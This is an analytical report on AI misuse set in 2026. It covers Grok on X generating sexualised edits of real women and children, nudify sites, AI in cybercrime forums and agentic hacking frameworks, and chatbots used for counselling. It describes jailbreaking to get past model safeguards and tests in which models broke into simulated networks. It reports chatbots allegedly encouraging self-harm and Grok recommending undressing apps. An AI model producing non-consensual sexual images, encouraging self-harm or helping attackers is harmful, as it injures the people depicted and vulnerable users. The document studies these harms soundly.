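Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on which sites are counted. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the London-based research institute ISD, found 181 sites with a combined 40 million unique visitors a month. In 2023 the research company Graphika found 34 providers with 24 million. ISD included face-swapping and clothes-changing tools that some visitors may have used innocently, so some of the increase may not reflect more abuse. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* tracked ten leading nudify sites and counted just over 10 million visits in October 2025, only 4 per cent more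 than six months before. ISD's own top ten averaged about 54 million visits a month that winter, so the two lists must differ greatly.

People can still hire specialists to make these images. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on the freelance site Fiverr, and three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some of this work may be for adult performers who want images of themselves, but 83 per cent of the offers included features that could produce deepfakes.

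### What the apps needed from other companies

A nudify site needs photographs, a way to take payment and a way to attract customers. The photographs are the easiest to get, since most people have a picture of themselves online. The payment services and the means of attracting customers came largely from mainstream companies, many of which may not have known what they were supporting.

The sites had worked harder to protect payment than any other complement. Gibson and colleagues found that eight of the 20 accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards, but 17 accepted cryptocurrency and five accepted only cryptocurrency. A card company that cut them off would therefore have made paying less convenient without stopping it. The usual difficulty with attacking a complement is that it may have substitutes of its own.

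Nudify tools were also widely advertised. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for them on Facebook and Instagram in 2025, although Meta, which owns both platforms, had promised to act against such ads. Eight of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied also ran affiliate schemes. Where the rate was public, these paid promoters 25 to 50 per cent of the revenue they brought in. Yet when ISD traced visits to the ten busiest sites, under 3 per cent came from display ads, under 4 per cent from social networks and 25 per cent from search engines. Over half came from people who went straight to the address. Some of those people must have first heard of the site through an ad, so the figures understate the effect of advertising. But even if every ad were removed, existing customers could still go straight to the sites.

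People could also get nudify apps through app stores. ISD easily found them in both Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

These companies gave the customer a file but did not distribute it. Anyone who wanted to humiliate the person pictured still had to send the image to people who knew them.

### Grok on X

Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and built its chatbot, Grok, into it. Users can prompt Grok by tagging it in a public reply. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok. Late that month users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs other people had posted, and Grok published the results in the same thread.

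On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes a second estimate, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

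| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models with some manual checks | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children |
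| Genevieve Oh | Grok's posts over 24 hours on 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

The estimates agree fairly well. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, and the Times figure to 200,000. The Center's total is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so by chance alone the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. That figure is a count of images and does not show how many children were in them.

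None of the three counts establishes that every image showed a real person who had not consented. Musk, for example, had asked for the image of himself. But such requests were probably rare. In a later sample of 1,526 sexual edits by Grok, Fontana and colleagues found only 57 in which the requester claimed to be the person pictured.

Oh also compared Grok with other leading sites for such images, which together averaged 79 an hour, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. That would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs, but the comparison understates what nudify sites produce, because they deliver most of their images privately. Sites with tens of millions of visitors a month must produce far more than 79 images an hour. Grok published far more of these images than the other sites did, and it may also have made far more.

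X restricted the function in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), it began allowing only paying subscribers to make images through Grok's account. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which went on making sexual images in private.

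Within days, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, according to *Grok'd* by CIR, a non-profit that investigates online abuse. Later that month, the European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. CIR also noticed a gap in Britain's Online Safety Act, which seemed to cover Grok inside X, where other users could see the results, but not on Grok's own website.

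### Why a built-in function spread so fast

Grok added little capability, since anyone could already buy a more explicit image elsewhere for 31 cents. An assessor who considered only what Grok could make, or the price of the nearest substitute, might reasonably have concluded that its marginal risk was small.

Fontana and colleagues explain what that assessment would miss. Making and spreading a sexual fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, finding and uploading a photograph, producing the image, and posting it somewhere else. On X, which already had the photographs and the audience, one public reply replaced all four steps.

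Each extra step gives people a chance to lose interest. Suppose 40 per cent of those who start any step finish it. With four steps, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6 per cent, reach the end. With one step, 40 per cent do, which is almost 16 times as many, even though people are no more malicious and the image is no better. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the effects of removing several small obstacles can multiply.

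ISD found that people typically made these requests in replies to pictures that women had posted themselves, often in threads that grew steadily more vulgar. The woman was therefore likely to see both the request and the result, which made a public reply more useful than a private file to someone who wanted to intimidate her. Other users could also see that the request had worked and copy it. In one hour on 7 January, CIR collected 1,625 requests for abusive edits, and over half contained similar or repeated wording.

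The rise after 31 December reflects both easy access and encouragement, and the daily totals don't show how much each contributed. Users could already edit images with Grok before Musk's post, when it was producing about 35,000 a day. His post gave the function enormous publicity and suggested that the owner of the network found this use of it funny.

Grok's safeguards were also weaker than those on similar tools. CIR points out that people had abused ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana far less visibly, although both could edit photographs. Some abuse may have gone unseen, because those tools work in private windows and nobody outside the companies can count the requests they block or the images they produce. Even so, a mainstream image editor can evidently have better safeguards. Henry Ajder, who co-wrote Deeptrace's 2019 survey, was still criticising Grok's weaker safeguards months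 later, in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, use the example of Grok to distinguish harms that require specialist adaptation of a model from harms that a product makes possible "out of the box". The difference largely determines who takes part. People who adapt a model have already decided what they want from it, but a default feature also reaches people who had no such plan and would never have looked for a nudify site. On a network with hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny share of them is a large number of people.

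### What users did after the restrictions

ISD counted more than 428,000 posts from November 2025 to the end of March 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance. Most came in the two weeks up to 11 January, and the number fell to 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some of the fall may reflect a fad passing, since requests peaked at the same time as news coverage.

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still complying with requests for sexual edits, contrary to ISD's impression that it had stopped. They collected about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged likely sexual edits, and a researcher checked each one. About 3 per cent of the conversations contained a sexual edit that a user had explicitly asked for. This is better evidence than ISD's impression because the team compared the requests with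 the images Grok returned.

That 3 per cent is not directly comparable with the Center's 65 per cent in early January, because the Center included any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. They have no figures from before the restrictions and do not claim a fall. Even so, the two percentages and the drop in requests together make a large reduction in public abuse seem likely.

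Of the 839 people behind the confirmed cases, 170 had made more than one request, and they accounted for 56 per cent of the cases. Nine people accounted for 20 per cent of the cases. One would expect this concentration if casual users gave up and committed ones stayed, but without earlier figures, it could also have been the pattern all along.

Nobody appears to have measured where the others went. Some may have moved to Grok's own app or to a nudify site, and others may have stopped. ISD's visitor figures are averages for the whole winter, so they cannot show whether nudify sites gained customers after 14 January. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for Graphika, describes X users asking Grok which app was best for undressing people and Grok replying with names and links, which suggests one way users could move from Grok to nudify services. Patane could not tell whether the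 users asking wanted a new tool or were advertising one. There is also no evidence of what users did when nudify apps disappeared from app-store searches.

The closest thing to a measurement concerns the earlier closure of MrDeepfakes. The site shut down after a service provider dropped it, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes on 4chan and two other forums that hosted similar material. For each forum, they combined its other pornographic sections into a "synthetic control", a weighted average that had tracked the deepfake section before the two events. They estimated the effect of the events from the gap that opened afterwards between the deepfake section and this average.

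Activity rose on all three. Compared with the control, one forum gained 737 deepfake posts and 111 newly active contributors a week, and another gained 103 posts labelled as AI-generated. 4chan's request board gained about 3,300 posts a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mostly moved activity to other sites.

Users displaced from MrDeepfakes could explain only part of the increase on the first forum. MrDeepfakes had accumulated about 49,000 posts in roughly seven years, or some 130 a week. Even if all its contributors had moved to the first forum and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase there. The increase also began in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. AI tools were improving all year, which would have increased posting in deepfake sections more than in ordinary pornography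 sections regardless of what Congress did. The study is good evidence that the two events did not suppress sexual deepfakes on these forums, but much weaker evidence that the extra posts came from displaced users. The forums also showed no sign of removing anything, so the study tested the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself.

X could answer part of the question about Grok from its own records. It knows which accounts asked for sexual edits in early January, whether they later subscribed, and whether they followed links to nudify sites. Fontana and colleagues applied for data on Grok in late 2025 under European rules that give researchers access, but X turned them down.

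## Cybercrime and AI coding tools

Grok let people with no technical skill make abusive images, and many forecasters expected AI to do the same for hacking. They expected a beginner to describe an attack in plain words and a chatbot to write the program. From early 2023, developers on cybercrime forums advertised chatbots for this, usually describing them as mainstream models without their safeguards. One developer promised anonymity and help with every kind of illegal activity. Journalists covered these products heavily, and security companies used the threat in their marketing.

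The forecast circulated in many versions, mostly without a date, so it is hard to say when it should have come true. It looked wrong for more than three years. In the autumn of 2026, attacks using AI rose sharply, though the chatbots built for crime seem to have contributed little to the increase.

### What people in the trade wrote

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of the predicted change in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI terms and kept the threads that began in or after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That gave them 97,895 threads up to December 2025. Their paper appeared in March 2026, and a revised version adds threads up to 10 July.

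A program grouped the threads into 122 topics. Eleven concerned AI, and none of those exceeded 100 threads in any month. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They chose 300 of these at random and another 300 from across the topics, and found the rest by using a language model to search for talk of AI coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The threads the model selected were misleading on their own. They were longer and more detailed, and someone who read only those would have thought AI coding was a large part of the trade. The random samples showed that few people discussed it, and that other uses of AI, which nobody had told the model to look for, were far more common. OpenAI's early misuse records had the same weakness.

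Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) do most of the work of a criminal business. One person could buy the equivalent of a whole gang and leave it running for income. In the milder one, "Vibercrime", skilled criminals work somewhat faster and more beginners join in, often with shoddy products, but the trade keeps its present structure. The name comes from "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it.

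### Why beginners preferred ready-made scripts

Up to the end of 2025, the forums had changed less than even the milder scenario would suggest. AI had mainly replaced cheat sheets, web searches for error messages and code copied from programming sites. Most of the people who gained could already program, and many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malicious code.

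Beginners had less use for AI because they already had a good substitute in the ready-made attack scripts that circulate on the forums, which they can run without understanding them. The makers sell these scripts, then give them away once they become less effective. AI-written code often contains mistakes, and forum users complained that a person who cannot program will not know which part has failed or how to ask for a fix.

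If one attempt with a chatbot takes *h* hours and produces a working program with probability *p*, the average time needed is:

$$\frac{h}{p}$$

Suppose that each attempt to write a program with a chatbot takes two hours. An experienced programmer who succeeds four times out of five needs 2.5 hours on average, which is faster than writing the program by hand if that takes six. A beginner who succeeds once in 20 attempts needs 40 hours on average, which is much slower than finding an existing script if that takes one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same chatbot can be a good substitute for one person's old method and a poor one for another's.

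Better code would not have helped beginners much, because programming is a small part of most cybercrime. Since the 2000s, criminals have increasingly rented what they need from specialists, such as access to hacked computers. Much of the remaining work is dull administration, like finding customers, answering their questions and turning the proceeds into usable money. Beginners also came to the forums for company, and many wanted to learn from other people and disliked the idea of talking to a machine.

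### What happened to the chatbots built for crime

WormGPT, the best known of these products, never appeared in 25 or more threads at a time. Users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which the bot discussed illegal subjects in general terms. Many reviewers found the products of little use, and Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that the products had helped a beginner to learn or to build a working tool. They cite Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, who had reached a similar conclusion from 160 threads.

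The makers of one widely reported product eventually agreed with their critics, describing it in a farewell post as an unrestricted ChatGPT and saying that anyone could get the same results from a free model or a well-known trick. Lin and colleagues studied 212 such services in 2023 and found that they ran on only eight underlying systems. The researchers did get basic malicious code from the services, so the products were not pure fraud, but customers were paying for something they could have got free elsewhere.

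Interest in these products faded after early 2024, and users went back to jailbreaking mainstream models, which means wording requests to get past the safeguards. By late 2024 this had become frustrating too, because new jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some users then turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the company cannot update a downloaded copy, but those models were slower and much less capable.

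Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards worked, which they admit is a surprising conclusion for a paper so critical of the AI industry. They have good evidence that safeguards made misuse more tedious, but weaker evidence of how much crime the safeguards prevented, since beginners who got past them reported few successes.

### Gains in bulk fraud

AI was most useful to people who already made money from high-volume work such as running spam websites, fake social media accounts or romance scams. Each page or conversation earns very little, so saving a few minutes on each matters. These people used AI to generate text for websites, images for advertisements and cloned voices for romance scams. One common scheme was producing and selling e-books, which typically earned a few hundred dollars a week. Even these methods took a lot of manual editing.

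Varied text also made fake accounts harder to detect, as it did for the Indian campaign workers who used ChatGPT to reword their posts. Forum users had long disguised automated accounts with random delays and gradual changes in activity, and AI gave them another way to do this.

The gains were often short-lived, because many people adopted the same methods and the supply of victims was shrinking. Owners of spam websites lost visitors when Google began to answer searches with AI summaries. Romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to legal AI companions instead, and that the remaining targets had become more suspicious. Some sellers of sexual chats responded by advertising a real woman and charging more.

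Hughes and colleagues also list logistics among the areas where AI made the most difference. Their evidence on logistics is strongest for bots and bulk messages. Through the end of 2025, they found almost no discussion of AI agents running servers or moving money, and no market for such services. Agents that took over dull maintenance work began to appear in the threads in 2026.

Almost all of this relied on mainstream products. When someone on a forum asked for a bot that could browse online shops like a human, others usually told them to use an AI company's own agent.

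### Why laboratory demonstrations misled

In much of the research behind the forecast, security specialists removed a model's safeguards in a laboratory and recorded what it could do. Hughes and colleagues consider such research a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. They compare it with work on Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips that researchers have studied closely but criminals hardly use.

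A laboratory team usually has skills and equipment that a forum user lacks. It can recognise and correct a wrong answer, which beginners could not do. The demonstration also shows only that a method works, not that it works better than the script a criminal already has. Getting a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email proves little about adoption if a free template works nearly as well. A laboratory attack also ends once the target is compromised, but a criminal still has to get paid without being caught. In the six-stage model by Anderson and colleagues that the paper draws on, a criminal innovation can fail at any of several later points.

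Published case studies can mislead because a single striking incident may show only that somebody tried a new tool. Security companies also have a commercial interest in making early experiments sound like a trend.

The forum evidence is also incomplete. Anyone can join the forums in the archive, so professional gangs and government hackers mostly talk elsewhere. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that an espionage group had used its coding assistant to co-ordinate ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. Forum posts would probably never have revealed that. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would soon have produced guides and services for sale on the forums. Their argument is convincing for methods that thousands of people use, but less convincing for methods used by a small group with good reason to keep quiet.

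### The forums in early 2026

From January 2026, many forum users began using Anthropic's model Claude for coding, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. The revised sample covers seven more months than the first and contains about 77,000 more AI-related threads. That is roughly 11,000 for each added month, compared with about 2,600 a month before, although changes in the archive may account for part of the increase.

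The benefits still went mainly to people with experience. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful from the tools, and others finished a project with AI but found that nobody would pay for it. Prices for software services fell. In one typical thread, people were taking low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI may eventually affect cybercrime most through the job market, if programmers who lose legitimate work turn to fraud. Testing a model's hacking ability would not reveal this route. So far the evidence consists of anxious forum posts about jobs, not a count of programmers who have turned to fraud.

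### The rise since September

The forum data end in July, shortly before the situation changed. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding and fixing software flaws at record speed, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

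Three weeks later the agency announced that the rise had begun. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that the attacks were fast and cheap and affected many sectors. The two statements are compatible if attackers mostly used weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new.

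The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which security professionals had designed to test their clients' systems. These frameworks let an AI model operate a set of hacking tools by itself. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. A typical attacker could already get everything the hacking tools offered. AI made the attacks faster, larger in scale and more persistent, and left less room for error at organisations that had neglected basic security.

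This fits the earlier forum evidence better than it first appears. Beginners had preferred ready-made scripts because they could use them without much understanding. A packaged framework has the same appeal, because someone else has already worked out how to instruct the model and check its results. As with Grok's editing function, how the tool was packaged probably mattered as much as the model. The frameworks are also closer to the Stand-Alone Complex than anything on the forums before July, though they automate only the attacks, not the whole criminal business.

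### Japan's breach reports

Monthly figures from Japan give a better idea of scale. The table uses the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), which summarises businesses' reports to the regulator about leaks of personal data through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
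| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's, and it had already been climbing since the spring. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 reports from businesses for the whole previous financial year, and they filed slightly more than that between April and September. The leaks since April involved about 260 million personal records, twice Japan's population, because many people were affected by more than one leak.

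The Commission's table does not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but nobody has published a breakdown by method. Reports can also outnumber attacks, because a company and its contractor may both report the same one. A single breach at a firm that stored data for 200 clients could add about 200 reports. The table counts reports by the month they arrived, so an October report may concern an earlier attack. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fivefold jump by themselves, and the timing agrees with the British account. The table is fairly strong evidence that attacks rose and weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

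### Open models and resold accounts

Attackers who used open-weight models and resold accounts were avoiding ordinary access to commercial models, where a company can refuse a request or ban the user. Open-weight models remove both obstacles. Requests from a resold account still go through the company's servers, so the company may notice the misuse, but if it bans the account, the attacker only has to buy another.

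The popularity of open models without safeguards suggests that the safeguards on commercial products had been keeping some attackers out. In 2024 and 2025, forum users could already run open models but got little from them, so weak capability was probably a bigger obstacle than refusals then. By autumn 2026, open models were good enough to be useful, and attackers were using them.

Price is a competing explanation. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may choose an open model simply because it is cheap. Many forum users bought resold accounts because they kept reaching the usage limits on their own accounts. Some buyers got nothing, since fake offers of Claude access had become a common scam by 2026. Hughes and colleagues propose measuring how well image safeguards work by tracking what sellers charge for forbidden images. Researchers could do the same for hacking. If access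 without safeguards costs much more than an ordinary subscription, the safeguards are probably having an effect.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit misuse of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. It planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

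Moonshot's cut lowered its model's score from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling the share of tasks it failed. But DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Attackers could download that model instead, so the best score available to them fell by 4.8 percentage points, about half as much as Moonshot's own score. The cut would have achieved more if DeepSeek had made a similar one.

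The remaining 81 per cent was still far above the 33.3 per cent that Kimi K3, the previous model, scored. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training in coding and many other fields. Ordinary programming skill is evidently useful for hacking, and a company can't remove it without ruining the product. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the released model matched one of Anthropic's closed models from June on three simulated networks. No open-weight model had done that before.

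Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have started the rise, because it came out in late October. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that a British and American study in July gave the older K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent in cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. If the attackers in September were using open models of roughly that standard, they did not need the best AI available, which would make sense for attacks on familiar weaknesses.

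### The hardest simulated network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's best-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

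Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, but even that would be high for an attack this cheap.

The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that public users face, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result does not show what the public could do with the commercial product, or whether the models could have gone unnoticed for five hours in a company with alert defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC nevertheless took the result seriously enough to tell organisations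 to reassess their resilience now.

This is also a laboratory demonstration, but some of the reasons for discounting earlier ones no longer apply. Those depended on an expert to correct the model's mistakes, and nobody did so here. Cost is hardly an obstacle either. The main remaining obstacle is access, because attackers cannot download these models or switch off their safeguards.

That obstacle may not last long. In July the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack ability, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. If so, an open model could match December's results between April and July 2027. By the same estimate, an open model could have matched April's breakthrough between August and November 2026, and the reported rise in attacks began in September. The timing may be a coincidence, since the attackers were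 using familiar weaknesses and may not have needed such a capable model.

### Right about capability, unproven about beginners

The forecast was wrong about chatbots built for crime. Few people got much use out of them, and the attackers of 2026 relied on general-purpose models and repurposed security software. The forecast was right about capability, but too early, so anyone who dismissed the whole idea because WormGPT was weak would have been badly prepared for October.

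We still don't know whether AI has turned beginners into capable hackers. Up to July 2026 the evidence was against it, at least on the open forums. The later figures do not settle the question, because a fivefold rise in breach reports could come from many new attackers or from the same attackers working five times as fast. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) seems to favour the second explanation, since it predicts more speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in what hostile groups want. But the packaged frameworks should suit beginners well, so new attackers are at least plausible.

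Police and researchers could find out whether established criminals or beginners are behind these attacks. They could check whether the people arrested had a history of hacking, and whether new forum members are reporting successes that only experienced members reported before. If a small number of established criminals are responsible, arresting them would remove a large share of the attacks. If thousands of beginners are responsible, arrests would achieve much less, and fixing the familiar weaknesses they all depend on would matter more.

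Hughes and colleagues advised policymakers not to panic, which was reasonable given evidence that ended in mid-2026. But they expected new criminal markets to emerge once ordinary companies had learned to automate whole jobs with AI agents. Forum users had adopted Claude at about the same time as legitimate programmers, so the use of agents in ordinary software firms may be a better early warning than tools advertised for crime.

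## General chatbots used for company and counselling

In the AI cases so far, someone set out to deceive, humiliate or rob another person. People who turn to a chatbot for company or counselling usually mean no harm to anyone. They bring it worries they might otherwise have taken to a friend or a therapist, or kept to themselves. If the chatbot is a worse substitute, they suffer the harm themselves, as people who moved from OxyContin to heroin did.

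### What companies and regulators prepared for

All the misuses on OpenAI's 2019 list had a perpetrator, such as a spammer or an impersonator. The company's August 2024 safety report on the model GPT-4o named a different kind of risk, emotional reliance, as a subject for further study, but gave it little weight. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had not specifically tested for this behaviour before release, and that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

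OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm. The company added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance in October 2025, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

Regulators had concentrated on products sold for mental health. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may therefore need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while a company whose general assistant discusses depression with millions of people may not. Woebot, a chatbot that delivered a form of talking therapy, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The rules had made the supervised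 product more expensive to offer without adding to the cost of the unsupervised chatbots people could use instead.

### How common this use is

In June 2026, 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier, according to a Pew survey reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. The share was almost half among users with severe psychological distress.

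Estimates for teenagers vary widely. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports a study in which almost one in five adolescents had used chatbots for this purpose. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) puts the figure in England at nearly 3 per cent, though it was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Wording may explain some of the gap, because a teenager who once asked how to sleep before an exam might count as seeking "advice" but not "support".

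The same behaviour looks rare in company records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classed 1.9 per cent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) put emotional conversations at 2.9 per cent of the total, and companionship and role-play together at below 0.5 per cent.

These figures are compatible with the surveys because the surveys count people, whereas the companies counted messages or conversations. A survey would count someone who asks for help with work 49 times and with a break-up once as a user of chatbots for personal support, though only 2 per cent of that person's requests were personal. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so even 1.9 per cent of them is roughly 340 million a week.

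Many of these people were using the chatbot for something else, not looking for a companion or a counsellor, when they began confiding in it. This took no new app, payment or appointment. Hamilton-Smith's view that offenders choose the easiest alternative seems to apply just as well to lonely people.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Companion apps, unlike general assistants, offer a relationship. On Character.AI, founded in 2021, people talk to characters, most of which other users created. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the app had caused his death. The defendants, who included Google, argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not legally a product.

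In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the case in October, according to Moen (2026) in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, so the court never decided whether the app had contributed to the death.

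Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational problems. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that it is still running while it looks for a buyer. Kentucky's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that its chatbots encouraged self-harm in conversations from 2025. The company has since added safeguards, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).

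The main cases against OpenAI are still open. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had started using ChatGPT as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, it argued that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

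A California court consolidated 12 such cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which covers a suit by the family of a 15-year-old who had also begun with schoolwork. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would spare the company the stricter liability that applies to products. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

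Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

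In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these percentages come to roughly 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

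The estimates are rough because the conversations are rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users are in crisis, and a detector catches eight of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It flags 18 people, ten of them wrongly, and misses two who need help. A small change in the rate of false alarms would greatly change the total.

In American national surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis. A weakness in how ChatGPT responds to them could therefore affect a great many people, but even an exact count of users in crisis would not show how many ChatGPT had made worse.

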